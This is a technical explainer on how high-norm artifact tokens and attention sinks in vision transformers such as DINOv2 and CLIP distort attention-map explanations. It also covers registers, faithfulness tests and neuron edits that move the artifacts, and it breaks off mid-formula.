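# How high-norm artifact tokens distort attention-based explanations of vision models

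## How a vision transformer's attention is turned into a picture

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words. It mixes information between the squares through an operation called attention, which gives each square a numerical weight. These weights are easy to extract and each corresponds to a place in the image, so researchers draw them as heat maps and often interpret the bright areas as the parts of the image that the model used. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) called this interpretation into question in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, where they reported that in many models some of the brightest spots are on plain background. Whether these spots make the heat map a worse explanation, and whether a map without them is a better one, depends on how the map is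 made and what an explanation should do.

### From image to class token

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) describes a network that first cuts an image into non-overlapping patches of P by P pixels. An image of H by W pixels yields N = HW/P² patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a patch token, a vector of fixed length D (768 numbers in the common ViT-Base model). It then adds a position embedding to each patch token, a learned vector that records the patch's place in the sequence, which the token would otherwise lack. It also puts a learned class token (CLS), which doesn't represent any part of the image, at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

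The tokens then go through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. If $z_{\ell-1}$ holds all the tokens as they enter layer $\ell$, then

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

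LN is layer normalization, which brings each token's vector to a common scale before a block uses it, so a token with an enormous vector does not enter attention at its full size. The "+ z" terms are residual connections. They add each block's output to the token's existing vector, so a token can accumulate content over many layers. After the last layer, the network normalizes the class token again and uses the resulting vector as its summary of the whole image, which a classifier can turn into a label.

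By the last layer, a patch token has repeatedly exchanged information with every other token. Its position in the sequence stays the same, so any map built from those positions still shows it at the location of its original patch. However, the architecture does not guarantee that its vector still describes the pixels there.

### The attention weights

Inside an attention block, learned linear maps give every token three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The class token's query $q$ meets the key $k_i$ of each token $i$ in a dot product, and a function named softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. The output for the class token is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

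$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The sum runs over all tokens, including the class token. Each layer does this in several parallel "heads", each with its own learned maps. ViT-Base has twelve heads per layer, each with $d$ = 64. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

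The exponential strongly affects how the picture looks. Suppose one of the 197 tokens gets a scaled score of 5 and the other 196 get 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, that token takes 148/(148 + 196), or 43%, of the attention, and each of the others gets about 0.3%. A colour scale stretched to fit the largest value will show one bright square on a dark background.

### Drawing the map

To make what people usually call an attention map, a researcher takes the class token's attention weights in the last layer, averages them over the heads and discards the weight the class token gives to itself. The researcher then arranges the remaining 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order of the patches. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, enlarge such a grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which produces a soft-edged heat map.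 Researchers still average the final block's attention over heads, as Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) do in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*.

Averaging the heads loses information, because different heads attend to different things. The map also leaves out the value vectors. A patch with weight 0.4 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.04 to the head's output. A patch with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2, which is five times as long, but the patch appears only a quarter as bright on the map. Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores, and note that this also leaves out the MLPs and all the earlier layers.

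### Why people read the map as an explanation

Much of the map's reputation comes from DINO, a training method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). DINO trains without labels. Two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops and distortions of the same image. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. When Caron and colleagues drew the class token's attention in the last layer, the maps outlined the objects in the image. They made some of the maps from larger images split into 8-pixel patches, which gave 3,601 tokens per image, enough to show contours. Different attention heads highlighted different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

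They also measured how well the maps locate objects. For each map they kept the brightest patches that together held 60% of the attention, and compared that region with hand-drawn object outlines from the PASCAL VOC 2012 benchmark. The overlap score was 45.9 out of 100 for a small DINO model with 16-pixel patches, but 27.3 for the same architecture trained with labels, which was hardly better than the 22.0 for a random baseline. A network can evidently recognise objects well even when its map locates them poorly, since the label-trained network was the more accurate classifier on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, scoring 79.8% against 77.0% for a linear classifier on DINO's features.

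*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the comparison across differently trained transformers and found that three other self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) could produce maps with overlap similar to DINO's. The late-layer maps of label-trained models and of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, were much worse.

Going from "the map outlines the dog" to "the model used the dog" assumes that the image summary is an average of local patch features, weighted by attention. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption. The formula for $o_{\mathrm{CLS}}$ does make the output a weighted average of value vectors, but the assumption also requires that each patch's value vector carry information about its own patch, and that anything else reaching the summary, such as the class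 token's own earlier content arriving through the residual connection, matter little. Lappe and Giese found that the assumption fails in large models.

### Names for the troublesome tokens

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A high-norm token is a patch token whose vector is far longer than those of most other patches in the same model. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by hand for the largest version of DINOv2, the successor to DINO, and warn that the value varies between models. Most of that model's patch tokens had norms below 100, and 2.37% exceeded 150.

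Other researchers select a fixed share of tokens instead. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% by norm, and Varma and colleagues use the top 2.37% in the eighth layer of the small DINOv2 model. This method always selects some tokens, even in a model with no real outliers. Darcet and colleagues examined six model sizes and found outliers only in the three largest, which did not include "small". The tokens that Varma and colleagues selected may therefore be fairly ordinary.

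An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from most other tokens, whatever its own patch shows. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a common explanation. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a token that has nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and an uninformative token receives the surplus. In vision transformers, that token is typically a background patch. The survey also formally defines a sink as a token that receives more than τ times the average total attention, counting attention from all tokens including itself. Its example of τ = 1000 can only suit long sequences. The average total is always 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the sequence, so no token in a 197-token sequence could qualify, and work on images needs a lower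 threshold.

The length of a token's vector and the attention the token attracts are different properties, though one token may well have both. When a token shows up on an attention map as a bright spot where the image has no meaningful content, the spot is an artifact. A register is an extra non-image token that takes over the role of high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues add registers before training and discard them at the output. Other researchers add a register to a model that has already been trained, which is called a test-time register.

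### Plausible maps and faithful maps

People want an attention map to match what a person would mark as important and to reflect what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness, and insist on keeping them apart. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew what the model used would not need the explanation. In their view, a heat map is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and the way to check it is to change the input. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful and would rather grade explanations by degree.

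Mask overlap tests plausibility. The researcher thresholds the map into a region, compares it with an outline a person drew around the object, and divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. This score is called the intersection over union (IoU), or Jaccard similarity, and the DINO numbers above use it. Chefer and colleagues ran the test on 4,276 ImageNet images with a label-trained ViT-Base. The plain last-layer map scored 46.4 out of 100, and attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, scored 55.4. *DAVE* (2026) uses a looser variant that measures how much of the map's total falls inside a box around the object.

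High overlap between an attention map and an object is useful for finding objects, but both high and low scores can mislead as evidence about the model. For example, if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that DINO's maps often contain spurious bright areas away from the objects, and attributes this to the class token's role in summarising the entire image. If that is right, some of those areas may accurately show where the summary came from, despite lying outside the objects.

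Deletion tests aim to measure faithfulness. The researcher removes patches in order of their brightness on the map and tracks the model's output. If the map correctly identifies the patches that mattered, accuracy should drop sharply early on when the brightest are removed first, and change little for a long time when the dimmest are removed first. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches to zero one at a time and scores a map by the difference between the areas under the two accuracy curves. In Chefer and colleagues' version, the plain attention map scored 24.0 for brightest-first removal, where lower is better, and 45.6 for dimmest-first removal, where higher is better. Rollout did better on both, with 20.1 and 53.1. Rollout also did better on mask overlap for that model, but the two kinds of test won't necessarily rank maps the same way.

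Deletion fills an image with blank squares unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked 90% of the pixels at random in ImageNet images, the accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images blanked in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task had survived, and most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input. They therefore proposed retraining the model after every round of removal, but this takes a lot of computation and tests a different network from the one that produced the map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the procedure favours blurry maps.

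Vision transformers accept a sequence of any length, so a researcher can remove a patch by dropping its token. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared this with blacking out patches for a convolutional network. The convolutional network's predictions shifted toward classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", which fit the pattern of black squares. Blacking out the regions that an explanation ranked highest changed its predictions about as fast as blacking out regions in a random order. The transformer with dropped tokens mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related one, and removing the regions its own explanation ranked highest changed its predictions clearly faster than following a random ranking. This is good evidence for dropping tokens where possible. But if a model uses background tokens for internal computation, dropping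 one may disrupt that computation as well as remove the pixels, so a fall in accuracy would not show that the pixels mattered.

Many deletion tests still fill in the deleted pixels with something, and the choice of filling affects the result. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 explanation methods with different fillings and got different rankings, for both a vision transformer and a convolutional network. They proved that the ranking depends on the filling even in a linear model, where one group of methods is optimal if the test sets the deleted pixels to zero and another is optimal if it adds random noise to them.

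The order of removal also causes a problem. In the usual procedure, the sky behind an elephant is removed only after the elephant, so the test never measures what the sky alone contributes. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found that common deletion scores could not distinguish some advanced methods from random maps. Their alternative removes each group of pixels separately and checks whether groups with higher scores on the map have more effect on the model's confidence. Its results correlate only weakly with the older scores, at about 0.2. This fits the view in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that tests of faithfulness are proxies resting on different assumptions. Doing best on a single deletion score therefore shows only that a map passed one such test, with one way of filling in the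 removed pixels and one order of removal.

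## Bright background patches in the class-token maps of DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues discovered the bright background patches because DINOv2 performed poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects in images without using labels. LOST worked well on features from DINO, but with DINOv2 it did only about as well as with supervised networks, even though DINOv2 gave strong results on tasks such as depth estimation.

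As Jiang, Dravid and colleagues explain in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), LOST links each pair of patches whose features have a positive similarity, then starts from the patch with the fewest links. That patch usually lies on an object, because background patches tend to resemble one another. LOST then adds similar patches and draws a box around the connected region. If a few background patches have very unusual vectors, one of them may have the fewest links, and LOST will then draw its box around part of the background, such as the sky.

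When Darcet and colleagues plotted DINOv2's last-layer attention maps, they saw small, bright spots scattered over plain areas of the image. They saw similar spots in DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images, and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Of the models they compared, only the original DINO, whose clean outlines gave attention maps their reputation, had maps without these spots.

### Where and when the high-norm tokens appear

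In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, the spots fall on patches whose output vectors are about ten times as long as usual. The lengths form two separate groups, so a single cutoff of 150 works for this model. DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of 14-pixel patches, so the 2.37% of tokens above the cutoff are about six of the 256 patches in each image.

Darcet and colleagues found that the norms of these tokens begin to diverge from those of other tokens around layer 15. They saw no outliers until about a third of the way through training. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the same kind of high-norm patches, again mostly in the background, in a 7-billion-parameter successor trained without a countermeasure.

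Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They did this right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed the tokens, so the result reflects the image itself rather than later processing. Patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours. A typical example is a patch of clear sky surrounded by more sky. A network can discard what such a patch shows and lose little information, because the patches around it show the same thing. *SinkPruner* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, likewise found that peaks of class-token attention in the image encoder coincide with high-norm tokens, mostly in locally repetitive areas.

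The outliers also appear more often near the border of the image than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers, who tend to put the subject in the middle. In the released DINOv2 model, they also found that the positions where outliers were most frequent formed vertical stripes. They traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank the position embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to a 7 by 7 grid without antialiasing, the smoothing that normally accompanies such a reduction. With antialiasing, the stripes disappeared. So the location of a bright patch can depend partly on how the training code resized the position embeddings.

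### What the high-norm tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues then asked what information the high-norm tokens hold. They used linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict some property from a token while the network stays fixed. If a probe predicts the property well, the token contains that information in an easily readable form. To test for local information, they trained one probe to predict where in the image a token's patch lies and another to reconstruct the patch's pixels. They trained the remaining probes to classify the whole image from one token chosen at random from it.

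| Probe of the largest DINOv2 model | Normal patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| Position, average distance from the true place | 0.79 | 5.09 | |
| Pixel reconstruction, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| ImageNet classification | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft classification | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car classification | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
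| CIFAR-10 classification | 97.1% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

The lower position score suggests that later layers overwrote much of the position embedding in the high-norm tokens. They did not erase all of it, since the score is still above the less than 1% expected from random guessing among hundreds of positions. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from these tokens appearing more often in certain places, which makes their positions easier to guess.

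In classification, by contrast, high-norm tokens outperform normal ones. Their advantage is only about three points on ImageNet but much larger on the aircraft and car benchmarks, where the classes differ in fine details. A random normal token from a photograph of an aeroplane is little help in identifying the type, while a high-norm token, which probably comes from the sky or the tarmac, is almost as useful as the class token. The pixels of a plain patch of sky can't contain that information, so it must have reached the token through attention from other parts of the image.

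Darcet and colleagues propose that large, sufficiently trained networks learn to use the tokens of redundant patches to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes support the claim about storage, but they don't show that the class token retrieves the stored information, because a probe can detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

### From a bright patch to the pixels beneath it

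When a high-norm token is bright on an attention map, the class token gives it a large weight. The mistake is to assume that this weight reflects the content of the token's own patch. By the last layer, the token holds less information about its patch than neighbouring tokens hold about theirs, and more about the image as a whole. If the class token takes in information about an aeroplane through a token from a sky patch, the map will show that patch as bright, which violates the patch integration assumption.

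An invented example shows how much a few such tokens can change the map. Suppose an image has 256 patches, and ignore the class token's attention to itself. Six artifacts each take 8% of the attention, or 48% together. Fifty patches on a dog share 40%, and the other 200 patches, all background, share the remaining 12%. The software that draws the map gives the largest weight full brightness and scales the rest in proportion.

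| Patches | Number | Weight of each | Brightness with all patches shown | Brightness with the six hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 6 | 8% | 100% | hidden |
| Dog | 50 | 0.8% | 10% | 100% |
| Other background | 200 | 0.06% | 0.75% | 7.5% |

On the full map, the dog is barely visible, at a tenth of full brightness, although each of its patches receives more than 13 times as much attention as an ordinary background patch. Hiding the six artifacts and rescaling the colours makes the dog the brightest part of the map, without changing the model or any of the attention weights it computed.

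In this example, the artifacts also lower the overlap score that Caron and colleagues used for DINO, which compares the object with the brightest patches that together hold 60% of the attention. On the full map, the six artifacts supply 48% and 15 dog patches supply the other 12%. The selected region therefore contains 15 of the dog's 50 patches and six background patches, for an overlap of 15/56, or 27%. With the artifacts hidden, 52% of the original attention is left. Sixty percent of that is 31.2%, which takes 39 dog patches, so the overlap rises to 39/50, or 78%. Editing the map can therefore raise this score substantially without any change to the model.

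Masking the six tokens inside the network is a different operation. If $A$ is the set of masked tokens, softmax distributes their share over the others in proportion to their existing weights:

$$a'_i = \frac{a_i}{1 - \sum_{j \in A} a_j}$$

Each dog patch would then receive 0.8%/0.52, or about 1.5%, of the attention. The class token's output would also change, because the sum would no longer include the value vectors of the six masked tokens. After rescaling, a map from the masked network would look exactly like the map with the six patches hidden, at least if the masking happens only in the last layer, but it would show the attention of a network with a different output.

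Neither version of the map shows what information the class token received from the artifact tokens, which took 48% of its attention. If those tokens carried information about the dog, the full map puts it in the wrong place and the cleaned map omits it. If they contributed nearly the same vector for every image, the cleaned map loses little that is specific to this image.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, provide direct evidence that a token's importance can differ from that of its pixels. Using a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet labels, they scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final vector and the class token. The highest scores fell mostly on background. They then covered the highest-scoring patches in the input image and ran the network again. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half of all patches covered, and in one setting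 it rose by 1.2%. When they covered the lowest-scoring patches instead, accuracy fell sharply.

These scores measure similarity to the class token, not attention, and the experiment covered far more patches than the few percent with high norms, so it tests the general point rather than the artifacts themselves. It also doesn't show that the network can work without such tokens. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) masked the strongest attention sinks in a CLIP model one at a time, and other tokens grew and became sinks in their place. A network that loses one patch of sky may well use another in the same way. Accuracy would then stay intact, and the particular pixels under a bright spot would have little to do with its role.

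Shi and colleagues regard high norms as a late symptom of a broader problem. They argue that training with only one label per image, combined with attention across the whole image, spreads information about the object into the much more numerous background tokens. They measured how often a model's highest-scoring patch falls inside the box around the object. The label-trained transformer scored 42.7%, a version with registers, which had no high-norm patches, scored 41.5%, and a convolutional network scored 68.4%. The transformer's score also stayed almost flat throughout training, whereas high-norm tokens in DINOv2 appeared only after a third of its training. When Shi and colleagues confined attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, its score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but its classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. If they are right, background tokens with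 ordinary norms can hold whole-image information, and a map without high-norm artifacts may still highlight patches whose own pixels contributed little.

### Smaller models and other architectures

Later studies checked how far the findings extend beyond the largest DINOv2 model. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, found high-norm tokens in the small version of DeiT-III, and found that registers only partly removed them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, which shares an author with that study, also found them in small DeiT-III models and in the base version of OpenCLIP, where the vectors were considerably longer than in the "huge" version. High-norm tokens therefore also occur in smaller models, contrary to a common simplification. Darcet and colleagues had already seen artifacts in base-sized DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models, and tied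 the outliers to size only within the DINOv2 family. The training method evidently matters as well as the size, but Darcet and colleagues say they could not fully determine which aspects of training are responsible.

Studies disagree about whether the small DINOv2 model produces artifacts. On ImageNet photographs, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found none in its norm maps, and the top 2% of tokens by norm classified images only slightly better than the rest, at 57.0% against 55.6%. Varma and colleagues got a compatible result in the middle of the same model. Removing the most active features of its highest-norm tokens lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by only 0.31%, compared with 0.65% in a control that used features learned from all tokens. But Valdivia Ortega, Lamm and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain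 Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2*, tested the small model on images of the eye and found high-norm tokens in the background. The model also gave more attention to empty or anatomically irrelevant areas than to tissue. The difference may arise because retinal scans contain large blank regions and look unlike everyday photographs. A model with clean maps on ImageNet may therefore still show artifacts on medical images.

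*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* replicated the probe results well for the largest DINOv2 model. Probes on high-norm tokens predicted the token's position with 7.6% accuracy, against 45.5% for normal tokens, and classified ImageNet images with 68.3% accuracy, against 50.0%. Both gaps are wider than in the original experiments. High-norm tokens also gave better classification in the base version of OpenCLIP (69.5% against 59.2%) and a medium-sized DeiT-III (79.0% against 69.2%), and in both models they were much worse for reconstructing pixels. The position results for these two models were less clear. In OpenCLIP, probes predicted the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from normal ones (8.2% against 6.8%), but with a larger average error. Position accuracy was low even for normal tokens in both models, so there was little position information to lose.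 The paper attributes DINOv2's stronger local information to a part of its training that requires the network to predict the content of hidden patches.

The pattern does not hold in two other architectures. Swin confines attention to small windows of neighbouring patches, and PVT reduces the grid of tokens in several stages. Neither has a class token, so the study averaged the attention from all tokens to draw their maps. In a small Swin model, high-norm tokens gathered in meaningful regions of the image. They were slightly better than normal tokens for reconstructing pixels and for classification, where they scored 76.2% against 74.1%. In a PVT model, high-norm tokens were worse for both tasks, scoring 63.5% against 69.3% for classification, yet their position could be predicted from them with 100% accuracy, against 37.8% for normal tokens.

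The study attributes the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve the spatial layout of the image. A simpler explanation may be that PVT's final grid has only 49 tokens, so the top 2% by norm is about one token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same square, a probe can get its position right without using any information from it. Either way, a high norm in these architectures does not reliably indicate that a token holds information about the whole image.

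### High attention without high norm

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* also distinguishes attention maps from norm maps, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as nearly interchangeable. A norm map shows the length of each patch token's vector at the output of the last layer, before the final normalization. In the largest DINOv2 model, the two maps look almost the same. In the 24-layer DINOv2-L, the next-largest widely used version, the study found images where one patch dominates the attention map but does not have an unusually long vector. It calls such a patch a high-attention token and concludes that an artifact in an attention map need not be a high-norm token.

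However, the two maps show the tokens at different stages. If $z_\ell$ again stands for the tokens after layer $\ell$, the attention weights in layer 24 depend on $z_{23}$, the tokens as they enter that layer. The norm map shows the length of $z_{24}$, after the layer's attention block and MLP have both added to each token. For example, if a token enters the last layer with length 300, almost all of it along one direction, and the layer adds a vector of length 250 in the opposite direction, the token leaves with a length of about 50. It can then be the brightest patch on the attention map and look ordinary on the norm map, even though its norm was high when the attention weights were computed.

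Jiang and colleagues found a drop of this kind in DINOv2-L. They tracked the length of the longest patch vector through the network, averaged over 1,000 images. It jumped at the MLP of layer 17 (counting from zero), and soon afterwards the class token began to concentrate its attention on single patches. The maximum length then fell so far in the last layer's output that they had trouble telling outliers from normal patches. They therefore identified outliers at the output of layer 22, which is the input to the last layer and the right place to look for an explanation of the last attention map. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also includes experiments on vision models, reports a matching pattern. A few extremely large individual numbers appeared in DINOv2-L's token vectors in the later layers, but none appeared in the final output.

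That study also helps to explain why long vectors attract attention even though layer normalization first brings every token to a common scale. If a few entries of a vector are enormous, they largely determine the scale, and normalization shrinks all the other entries to nearly zero. For example, a vector of 1,024 numbers in which one entry is 300 and the rest are around 1 in size has a standard deviation of about 9.4. After normalization, the large entry is about 32 and the others are about 0.1. Tokens with the same enormous entry are therefore nearly identical when they enter the attention block, whatever their patches show, and the learned key map can give all of them a key that scores highly with most queries. The study demonstrated this effect of normalization in language models, and it is a plausible mechanism for vision transformers too, since they apply layer normalization at the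 same point.

The replication's own data partly fit the layer explanation. In the last block of DINOv2-L, certain patches had unusually long key vectors and unusually short query and value vectors, so they already stood out when the attention block received them. Only a very small subset of these patches still had high norms at the output, but their presence shows that the last layer does not bring every outlier back to normal. Darcet and colleagues also counted the Large size among those with outliers. However, they trained their own Large model on a different dataset for some of their experiments, and its last layer may behave differently from the released model's.

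The layer explanation is likely but not established. A direct test would be to check whether the brightest patches on the last attention map, in the images from the replication, have the longest vectors at the input to the last layer. The best evidence so far is an intervention by Jiang and colleagues, who edited the neurons that create the outliers in DINOv2-L and found that the high norm and the attention moved together to whichever patch they chose.

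Even if this explanation is correct, high norm and high attention are different properties. In the CLIP model that Lu and colleagues studied, the norms of two or three tokens per image grew extremely large over several middle layers, but these tokens received a large share of attention from all tokens only towards the end of that growth. The researchers counted a token as a sink if the class token gave it at least as much attention as it gave itself, and some of the tokens with extreme norms did not meet this test. The choice of measure and layer therefore matters when cleaning attention maps. In DINOv2-L, hiding patches with high output norms will leave some of the brightest artifacts in place, so the norms at the input to the last layer or the attention weights themselves are better criteria.

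## Moving the bright patches, and whether they carry image content

Before editing DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues worked on a smaller network, the base version of OpenCLIP with 16-pixel patches, to find the part that creates the high-norm tokens. Their edits also show that the position of a bright spot can mean little, and they provide evidence in a dispute about what these tokens contribute to the network's output.

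### The neurons that create the outliers

The hidden layer of an MLP block consists of neurons, 3,072 of them in a standard ViT-Base. For each token $x$, neuron $n$ computes a number $h_n$, its activation, and adds a fixed learned vector $w_n$ to the token in proportion to that number:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n h_n(x)\, w_n + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. A single neuron can therefore lengthen a token enormously if its activation and its vector are both large.

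As in DINOv2-L, the length of the longest patch vector jumped at a single MLP, here the one in layer 6, and attention sinks followed right afterwards. Jiang and colleagues then compared how the neurons in that MLP responded to the highest-norm patch and to a random ordinary patch. On the highest-norm patch most neurons stayed near zero, but fewer than ten fired strongly in image after image. These neurons fired at all the outlier positions in an image, not only at the largest outlier. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons, and they search for them as follows:

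1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a cutoff, which is 75 for this model.
2. For each MLP neuron in the layers up to layer 5, average the activation over the marked patches in each image, and then over all the images.
3. Rank the neurons by this average and keep the top ten.

The search stops just before the layer where the norms jump. Some neurons in earlier layers fire at the positions where outliers later appear, and editing them automatically changes the activations in layer 6. For DINOv2-L, the researchers used a cutoff of 150, searched up to layer 17 and kept 45 neurons.

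### Moving the spots

The ranking shows only that these neurons fire where outliers appear. To test whether they cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues changed their activations while the model was processing an image. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation on any token to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 2, 0.1, 9 and 0, and the second token is the target, the new activations are 0, 9, 0 and 0.

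When the target was a random patch, that patch ended up with a high norm and a large share of the class token's attention in the last layer, and the other patches lost both. With several targets at once, the researchers could arrange the bright patches in patterns, including a heart.

The same edit on randomly chosen neurons did not move the outliers. It still failed when the researchers gave the random neurons the high activations of the register neurons, so a large activation is not enough to move them. The vectors $w_n$ of the register neurons, unlike those of random neurons, have unusually large entries in the same few dimensions. This fits the earlier finding that a few enormous entries make a token attract attention.

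When editing a model puts a heart on its attention map, the heart doesn't show that the model found a heart-shaped region important. In an unedited model, the position isn't arbitrary, since outliers tend to appear on patches that resemble their neighbours. But a bright spot from an outlier indicates that the register neurons fired there, perhaps because the patch was plain. It gives no reason to think that the patch's content influenced the output.

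The network needs the outliers, but they can be moved outside the image. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero on all tokens, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. In zero-shot classification, the model compares the image's vector with vectors for the class names, without training a classifier. When they instead moved the activations to an extra token outside the image, called a test-time register, accuracy stayed at 71.3% and the artifacts disappeared from the attention maps. The extra token starts as a vector of zeros, but using random values or the average patch instead made almost no difference.

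The masking experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they masked the strongest sinks, other tokens took over in a rough order, each one only after enough of the tokens ahead of it were gone. Masking a token leaves the register neurons able to fire elsewhere, which may be why the network could replace a masked sink but could not make up for zeroed neurons.

One edit may not be enough for every model. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a test-time register in SigLIP2, an image encoder trained with text, whose outliers are especially severe. A second pattern of outliers could remain after the first edit, so the researchers had to apply the method again.

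### Putting a sink on written text

Jiang and colleagues also used the edit to test what happens to a patch's content when its token becomes an outlier. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object leads the model to name the word instead of the object. For example, it might label a mug with "piano" written on it as a piano. They took about 1,000 such images from the RTA-100 benchmark, used text-recognition software to find the largest area of text in each, and moved the outliers onto the patches in that area. The attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text with its average colour gave almost the same result, 7.6%.

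The edit changed about 0.02% of the network's neurons and no pixels, yet it worked as well as hiding the text. It evidently acted before much of the text's meaning had spread to other tokens. The attack's low success rate also suggests that the edit did not simply scramble the image's vector. The researchers compared that vector with the real label and the attack label, and a scrambled vector would presumably have matched the attack label about half the time.

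The typographic experiment is stronger evidence of lost local content than the probes by Darcet and colleagues, which found little information about position and pixels in high-norm tokens. Those tokens came mostly from plain patches, which had little local content to begin with. The patches in the typographic experiment contained text that normally changed the model's answer, and after the edit the answer stopped depending on it. If these outliers attract attention as they did in the random-patch experiment, an attention map of the edited network would show the text as its brightest region even though the text had almost no influence on the answer.

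### The case for a constant

The pixels under a sink may not explain its role. Some researchers think the token mostly serves to add nearly the same vector for every image, like the constant term $b$ in the MLP formula. Su and colleagues list this "implicit attention bias" among the main theories of attention sinks.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* changed the two largest entries in the token vectors of a large CLIP model, at the layer where they first appear. Accuracy dropped significantly when these entries were set to zero, but hardly changed when they were set to their averages over many images. The model's accuracy therefore depended on the entries being large, but the same two values worked well enough for every image.

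The study then turned to DINOv2 models trained with four registers. In the largest, the enormous entries appeared in only one register, which also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer. The researchers replaced all four registers at the output of every layer with their averages over 10,000 training images, and measured ImageNet accuracy:

| DINOv2 with four registers | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
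|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Registers fixed at their averages | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

These registers could no longer pass on anything about the image, yet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

Jiang and colleagues went further and removed the extra token altogether. They zeroed the register neurons in OpenCLIP and gave each attention head a fixed key $k'$ and value $v'$, the averages for a test-time register over 1,000 images. With these, the head's output for a token with query $q$ is

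$$o = \frac{e^{q \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\, v' + \sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}\, v_i}{e^{q \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}} + \sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

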